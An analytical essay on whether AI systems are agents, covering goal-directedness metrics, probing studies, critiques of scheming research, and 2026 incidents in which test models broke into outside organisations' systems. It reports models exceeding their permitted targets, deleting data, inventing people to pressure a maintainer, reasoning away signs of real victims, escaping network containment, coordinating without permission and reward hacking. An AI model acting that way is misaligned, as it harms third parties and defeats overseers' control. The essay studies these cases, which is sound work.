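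Other critics think that both "tool" and "agent" miss what matters. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models let people use information that others have accumulated. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also work by simplifying. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain dealers sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat to raise its grade, at the farmers' expense. A language model likewise compresses an enormous amount of text, and its user is indirectly dealing with the people who wrote that text.

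Farrell and Shalizi add that people have long mistaken bureaucracies, nations and markets for beings with intentions, and they consider it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The comparison is useful for asking what a model leaves out and who gains from it. But a person can tell a model to clear a backlog by Friday and then watch it draft a letter, which isn't possible with a market.

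Farrell and Shalizi also make a more technical argument, that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", because only the training process optimises anything. They cite Hägele and others (2026), who found that models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. The first point can't rule out agency. Herbert Simon, from whom Farrell and Shalizi take much of their framework, held that people don't optimise either and usually settle for what is good enough. The second point matters more, since a system that falls into confusion is not pursuing a goal. Researchers can measure how often this happens. *How to Count AIs* mentions AI systems that complete software tasks that would take an expert nearly five hours, which a system that always became confused could not do.

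### A measure of goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal explains and predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their example is another mouse, which starts between two squares and can smell which one has the cheese. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain (left or right) and a possible goal (getting the cheese).
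2. Imagine choosers who pursue that goal with every degree of skill, from hopeless to perfect, and who are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the imaginary chooser whose behaviour best matches the real mouse's.
4. Take the probability which that chooser gives to each of the mouse's actual choices, and average the natural logarithms of these probabilities.
5. Subtract the same average for a coin-flipper, which is ln 0.5, or −0.693.

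Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best-matching chooser also does so 90 percent of the time, so the average is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325.

The score is −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Over ten choices, the mouse's behaviour is about 40 times as likely under the goal as under coin-flipping (e to the power of 3.68). MacDermott and colleagues report scores of 0.19 for 80 percent and 0.69 for 100 percent, and the same arithmetic reproduces both.

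| Choices towards the goal | Average logarithm | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | −0.325 | 0.37 |

The last row shows a mouse that usually avoids the cheese. It scores as high as a mouse that usually finds the cheese, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

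A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for pursuing cheese if the cheese is on the right only half the time. The measure therefore distinguishes pursuing a goal from repeating a movement. Easy goals also score lower, because reaching a target is weak evidence of trying when most routes lead there. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score for reaching it fell, even though the simulated agent still behaved perfectly.

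To apply the measure to the insurer's program, a researcher would have to consider more than one goal, such as "clear the backlog" and "write to doctors." A program with either goal would write a letter when a record is missing, but only a program with the second goal would also write one when the file is complete. A fair test needs many claims of both kinds, and the researcher has to be able to run the program on them, because a record of what it did last week isn't enough.

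The score depends heavily on which goals are considered. Almost any predictable system gets the top score if the goal is "to do exactly what it did". For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. A system can also score low because nobody thought of its real goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

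Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese, some protein or an end to hunger, and researchers can't always tell which by watching it. If they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering looks the same as pursuit. With two mice in the maze, each may be guessing what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

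They are right that every score is relative to a model, but two researchers who agree on the model can still check each other's result. The black hole example shows that some situations provide no evidence about a goal, which is a reason to test in others. The objection about precision is harder to answer. An experiment can show that the claims program wants to clear the backlog rather than, say, make the manager's figures look good only if somebody finds a case where one can happen without the other.

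### What researchers have measured

A system may miss a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. In one task, they asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained a random error, so a careful builder would measure several times. In a separate task, the models only had to estimate a block's height, which showed how well they could measure. The researchers then simulated the towers that each model would have built if it had used its full ability. The score is

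(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose towers made from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the model could average 17 by using its full ability, and its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. On some tasks, most scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements, although they estimated heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the results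 of their own actions. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it finds its way through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

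Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt predicted 97 percent of the model's moves in this maze, and a habit from training may explain many of the rest.

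The researchers trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58 percent would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the maze. Some of the agreement must be chance, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze.

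The researchers also found signs of planning. A probe applied to the model's activity before it began to reason predicted its first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. A probe applied to its activity after reasoning predicted the next move in 66 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This is modest evidence of a little forethought, which is one of Margaryan's requirements for agency. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity to move the goal on its internal map, its moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, so they have not shown that the map guides the moves.

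### The lesson of the signing apes

Experiments like these are less exciting than stories of AI systems that lie or resist being switched off, but exciting stories have misled researchers before. *Lessons from a Chimp*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" (the secret pursuit of unwanted goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, took this as a new phrase. They didn't ask how often she paired signs by chance, or whether she was naming the water and then the bird.

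The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast, but he recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". This looks more like repeated signing to get an orange than like grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, told it to "achieve YOUR goal at all costs", and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled the developers' oversight. This shows that models can do so under such an instruction, but not that they tend to without one. Studies also quote a model's written reasoning as if it were a record of its thoughts, although models often leave out what influenced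 their answers. When researchers added hints about the right answer to questions, models frequently followed them but mentioned them only 20 to 30 percent of the time.

The paper recommends fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories, and not saying that a model "wants" or "knows" something unless the evidence supports it. For the insurer's letter, one control would be to rerun the program on the same claims without the Friday deadline, and another would be to rerun it with a rule against contacting outsiders. If it writes just as many letters in every version, the deadline didn't prompt them.

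Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk of scheming, and they accept that AI agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For example, an agent asked to fix some code may decide to download a software library first. The letter to the doctor is a step of this kind, and it can be the program's own without being secret, hostile or part of a larger plan.

### Why a result covers one running system

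These measurements describe a particular system doing a particular task. The same weights can behave differently with another prompt or other tools, as GPT-OSS-20B did when the maze contained a useless key. Combining systems under one name can even reduce the score for a goal to zero. Suppose the insurer runs two copies of one model on disputed claims, telling one to look for reasons to pay and the other to look for reasons to refuse. Each picks the option it was told to favour 90 percent of the time, so each scores 0.37 nats for its own goal. But someone who pools an equal number of decisions from both, to measure whether "the AI" has a goal of paying claims, will find that it pays half of them and scores 0.

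A researcher can recover the pattern by including each copy's instruction in the analysis, as MacDermott and colleagues advise for systems that receive their goals as input. The pair then scores 0.37 for following their instructions. This is a real finding, but only about this model, with these tools, on claims like these, so it doesn't extend to a rival's model, let alone to the AI industry.

A group can be an agent, and Kenton and colleagues treat a firm that sets prices as one. "The chip maker raised its prices to increase its profit" can therefore be literally true, with the company as the agent. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes treating AI as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It describes this as a claim about what AI systems do, not what they are, and applies it only to some of them. But a state can act as a single agent because its government makes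 decisions for it. AI systems that belong to competing companies have no shared procedure for making decisions, so Winner's objection to "mankind" also applies to "AI".

### Which one acted

Even when everyone agrees that a program chose a step, it may be hard to say which one. *How to Count AIs* tells a story about a routine improvement to a home network. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, starts seventeen copies of itself, and programs running on other companies' models join in. Three months later, FBI agents tell the owner that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. A program that called itself a certain version of Claude had approved the route, but nobody can trace that program, and some of the others no longer exist.

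One could count the eighteen Claudes as one agent because they share weights, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. One could also count them as part of a larger agent that includes the other companies' programs, because they worked together. We usually count people by their bodies. A model has no equivalent of a body, since even a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

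These ways of counting serve different purposes. The weights explain a tendency all the copies share, such as writing to outsiders when a deadline is close, and the developer can change it in every copy by retraining the model. The individual run explains a particular letter, because only that run had this claimant's file and this manager's deadline. "The model wrote to the doctor" is misleading if thousands of other runs of the same model handled similar claims that day and wrote to nobody.

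Copying can also divide a single act between two runs. Suppose the claims program decides to write to the doctor, then starts a copy with the same memory to send the letter while the original moves on to the next file. The copy has a record of making the decision, although the original made it before the copy existed.

*How to Count AIs* suggests that, for some legal purposes, we should define an AI agent by a stable set of goals, so that programs with the same goals count as one agent. This is circular, because a researcher must know which choices belong to an agent to measure its goals, but on this proposal its goals determine which choices belong to it. Kenton and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when their method classed a person and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent. In another example, the same training setup came out as one agent or two, depending on how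 much detail they included.

A researcher can start with a provisional assumption about what counts as one agent and test it. For the insurer, the natural starting point is a single run, with its prompt, its tools and a log of what it did. The researcher could tell one run that doctors have stopped answering letters and see whether the other runs stop writing too. If they do, the runs are sharing information, and it may be reasonable to treat them as one agent for this task. If they keep writing, they are separate agents with the same weights.

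## The 2026 break-ins by AI models: who did what, and who answers for it

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. Investigators had logs of the runs and, in several cases, could restart a run from a chosen point with one detail changed. The logs and reruns make it possible to check which human decisions mattered and which steps came from the model.

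### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents. Each began with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player has to break into a made-up company's computer and find a hidden piece of data. Attacking something was therefore the assignment, but attacking outsiders was not. Some decisions and mistakes by staff were common to all four cases:

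- They told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.
- They left out the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, as is standard in such tests.
- They did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.
- They did not monitor the runs closely enough to notice. Anthropic found the earliest incident, from January, only in August.

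| Model | What else people had set up or got wrong | What the model did unasked | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Broke into an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read someone's personal information | Assumed that the machine belonged to the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Broke into the real company's systems, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was taking part |
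| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | Ran tests, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| Mythos 5 | The exercise contained credentials that opened a way to the internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |

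Anthropic has given two different accounts of these events. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models, which had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulations. In September the company withdrew this account and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. A company can gain from either account, because blaming the set-up protects its product's reputation and blaming the model draws attention away from its staff. The experiments behind the September account are more useful than the company's choice of which to blame.

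The researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during its run, without any context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way during the run. The researchers then restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, and made the internet look more obviously real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on acting against outside systems stayed at about 45 percent.

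Opus 4.7 behaved differently. Unsurprisingly, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model had already recognised this. With a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the share of restarts in which the model accessed the system fell from 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining access was reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the share to zero. This is strong evidence that leaving out the rules about permitted targets contributed to the break-in.

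A working way to give up would also have helped. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried eight times to abandon the task. When the researchers gave the internal research model permission to quit without penalty, it quit in every restart within four steps of losing its target. Its decision to stop attacking a real company, made without that permission, looks partly like luck. In restarts from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time. In July, Anthropic had cited that decision as a reason for cautious optimism.

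### What the British replay shows about agency

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, explains that staff deliberately gave the models internet access and had the developers' filters switched off to find the limits of what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the model the false impression that no permitted solution existed. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

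Seven models attempted the exercise a total of 122 times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions made an attack possible, but most runs under similar conditions did not produce one.

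AISI then replayed the worst case. A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited this summary at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They let some copies of the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. They asked other copies whether the attack would hurt a real person.

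After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the limits of the test. Yet even with all 16 edits, the copies that continued the task kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction was therefore far more effective at preventing attacks than facts about who would be harmed.

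If an agent is something whose behaviour can be predicted from a goal, the attack supports describing Mythos 5 as an agent trying to solve the exercise, since that goal predicted the attack whether or not the maintainer was real. It is also evidence against the claim that Mythos 5 was trying to solve the exercise without hurting anyone. The model also found new routes when old ones failed, which a steamship stuck on a sandbank cannot do. In Anthropic's incident, it needed an email address to publish its software, so it looked for a phone number to get one, then tried to find money to pay for the number. Finally, it went back to looking for an email service and found a free one that required no phone number.

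The claim that Mythos 5 acts for reasons, as people do, is weaker. If a man says he is throwing stones at windows only because they belong to a film set, but keeps throwing after he learns they belong to a neighbour, the film set was not his reason. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its attack did not depend on this. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file showing only that the project used AI coding tools. They suspect that training for task completion is the cause, but they had too little information about the training to test this.

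The replay began with the attack already planned, so the model may have persisted partly because it was already following a plan. Anthropic found direct evidence of this. When staff reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could attack, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. The same effect may explain an apparent conflict between the two investigations. In Anthropic's restarts, a plain statement that the model had reached a live host on the public internet always kept it from publishing the software by its original route. Anthropic put that statement in the latest result, early in the run, while AISI put its edits in a summary of past work, just before the attack.

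Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it received were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

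### "Went rogue"

During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They coordinated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

The New York Times headline was "OpenAI says its models went rogue and attacked a digital library." The Washington Post also wrote that the models "went rogue", and Wired that they "escaped containment". In Fortune, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) suggests stealth as well. News outlets soon applied "went rogue" to the other cases. TechSpot used it for Anthropic's models, and the standfirst of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) used it for AISI's. Readers can't tell from the phrase that OpenAI's models broke through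 a barrier, while Anthropic's used access that staff had left open by mistake and AISI's used access that the institute had given them on purpose.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio collected the first three headlines in Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*. He objects that they "skip the entire story". By his account, OpenAI removed the model's safeguards, trained it to find security flaws "and then acted surprised that it found them". He thinks the public should ask which human decisions led to the behaviour, not why the model did it.

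Salvaggio is right about the safeguards, and OpenAI's later disclosures added to his case:

- In training, some models had received rewards after cheating, including one that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate and copied the answer.
- Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.
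- Staff saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

Salvaggio makes one mistake, writing that OpenAI chose to test the model on a machine with a live network connection. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI chose to provide this connection but had meant to keep the models offline. Salvaggio's description would fit AISI's test better.

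His two questions also depend on each other. OpenAI studied what the models did and wrote, and found that its training had rewarded cheating. An investigator who refused to ask why the model did it would have struggled to find which human decision to correct.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the model "went off and did this hack all by itself". Both statements are true if they mean that no one ordered the hack. But people had directed the models to attack software, rewarded them for getting results, and set them tasks that might have no solution, without a good way to give up. OpenAI discloses most of this in the same document, but someone who reads only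 the phrase "no human directed" would not learn it.

A fair account of a break-in needs to cover both the model and the people who set it up, because changing either the model or the set-up made a large difference in tests. When OpenAI ran the same models with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, their tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold, CyberScoop reports. AISI tested different models in the same set-up, and the share of runs with an attempted attack ranged from 0 to 60 percent. An account that mentions only the model or only the set-up leaves out something that could have prevented the break-in.

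A sentence that includes both might read:

OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models' training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and staff had already seen warning signs. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, though nobody had told them to leave the test.

This is too long for a headline, but "OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in a test with safeguards reduced" has 11 words, the same as the New York Times headline. It drops the word "rogue", which implies that the models had turned against their assignment. OpenAI found that they were mostly trying too hard to complete it.

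Each of the headlines named OpenAI, so readers could tell whose models they were. By the day after the technical report came out, Axios had also written about the company's own conduct, making OpenAI the subject of its headline about the warning signs. The phrase "went rogue" may still have misled readers, but officials went to OpenAI for answers. Fifteen state attorneys general asked the company for more details, and Alabama's sent it a subpoena.

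### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada did try to distance itself from a program, the chatbot on its website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page of the website that ruled out claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

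In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

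The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't decide whether a chatbot can act. Air Canada had provided no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal needed only to find that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the same reasoning would have applied to a wrong price on an ordinary web page.

### Why a principal answers for an agent

The airline's argument was odd because the reverse is mostly true under agency law, which covers people (agents) who act for others (principals). A principal is bound by what an agent does with the principal's authority, and often by what outsiders could reasonably think the agent had authority to do. If a shop assistant sells a coat at the marked price, the shop is bound by the sale, even if the manager had privately told the assistant to keep the coat for someone else.

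Employers also answer for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer has forbidden the conduct. In an English case of 1862, a bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver blocked a rival's bus anyway and damaged it, and the court held the company liable because he had been doing his job, though badly. Employers are not liable when an employee is on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own", such as taking the employer's cart on a private errand.

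If the models had been employees, calling their actions "unsanctioned" would have been a poor defence for the companies. Anthropic reports that its models were always trying to solve the exercises they had been given, which makes them like the bus driver. OpenAI's case is closer to a frolic, because some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the whole group. Even then, an employer who had ignored earlier warnings about an employee could be liable for its own carelessness.

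The comparison has a legal obstacle, because an agent in this sense must be a person or an organisation. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This leaves companies no one else to blame, but it can also be more lenient on them than treating programs as employees. When a tool causes harm, the victim usually has to show that its owner was careless or that its maker sold a defective product, whereas an employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself. If the insurance company's claims program sends private records to the wrong doctor even though the company made every reasonable check, the company might not be liable, but it would probably have to pay if a clerk had carelessly made the same mistake.

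Margaryan and others fear that calling a program an agent lets companies avoid responsibility. If courts gave the word its legal meaning, it could instead make companies liable for what their programs do. The main difficulty is that an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and it is unclear how a program could commit one. To judge carelessness, courts could ask what a reasonable person would have done in the program's place, as they already do with people. A human tester who uploaded malicious software to a public site without checking whether the site was real would fail that standard. Wrongs that require intention are harder to establish. Computer crime laws in the United States and Britain generally punish people who mean to gain access without permission, and prosecutors could struggle to prove that intention if no employee had it.

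More than one party may also count as the principal. In AISI's test, Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI had set the task and allowed internet access. British judges decided a similar case in 1946, after a harbour authority had lent out a crane with its driver and he injured someone. They held the authority liable, rather than the firm that had hired the crane, because the authority still controlled how the driver operated it. Control over an AI model is divided between the developer, who shapes its general tendencies, and the user, who decides on the task, the tools and the supervision. A court could divide the damages in the same way, but victims shouldn't have to work out each party's share before they get compensation.

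Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was also at fault. The rule doesn't settle whether AI systems are autonomous.

### Giving the program a legal identity

Some proposals would let the victim claim against the program itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Supporters of this status can point out that legal persons don't need minds. Companies own property and pay damages, and under maritime law a creditor can have a ship arrested and sold over an unpaid claim, even though nobody thinks the ship did wrong.

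More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. They objected in part that a legal entity such as a company needs people behind it to represent and direct it. A program has only the money someone gives it, so a company could run a risky agent as a separate legal person, leave it with little money, and let the victims sue it. Lawmakers could require the agent to hold funds or insurance, but they can require insurance without creating a legal person, as they do for cars.

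The ship is also a less helpful precedent than it seems. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner because the ship is valuable and exists in one place. If a court seized one copy of a model, every other copy would keep running, and the agent that did the damage may have stopped existing when its task ended. It is also not obvious that punishing a program would add anything to repairing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could deactivate the research model mainly responsible and restrict access to it, as it did, without deciding whether the model deserved it.

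The Commission never made robots legal persons. The European Union instead revised its product liability rules to cover software, and member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will be liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Only individuals can claim compensation under these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another basis for its claim. Idaho and Utah have gone further than the Commission and prohibited legal personhood for AI.

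The best case for giving AI agents a legal identity is for those that nobody admits to running. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that outlives its owner. For such an agent, a fund or account that a court could seize would be better than nothing. The "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs* avoids the worst objection to electronic persons because it would have a responsible human behind it. It would still need rules to stop that human from leaving it without money.

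It would also depend on agents being identifiable when they cause harm. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model had carried it out, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July by investigating activity on its own network. Registration would have helped only if the agents had carried their registered identity, and agents that break in with other people's credentials do not. A law requiring developers to log what their agents do, and to search those logs after a reported attack, would have been more useful to Hugging Face.
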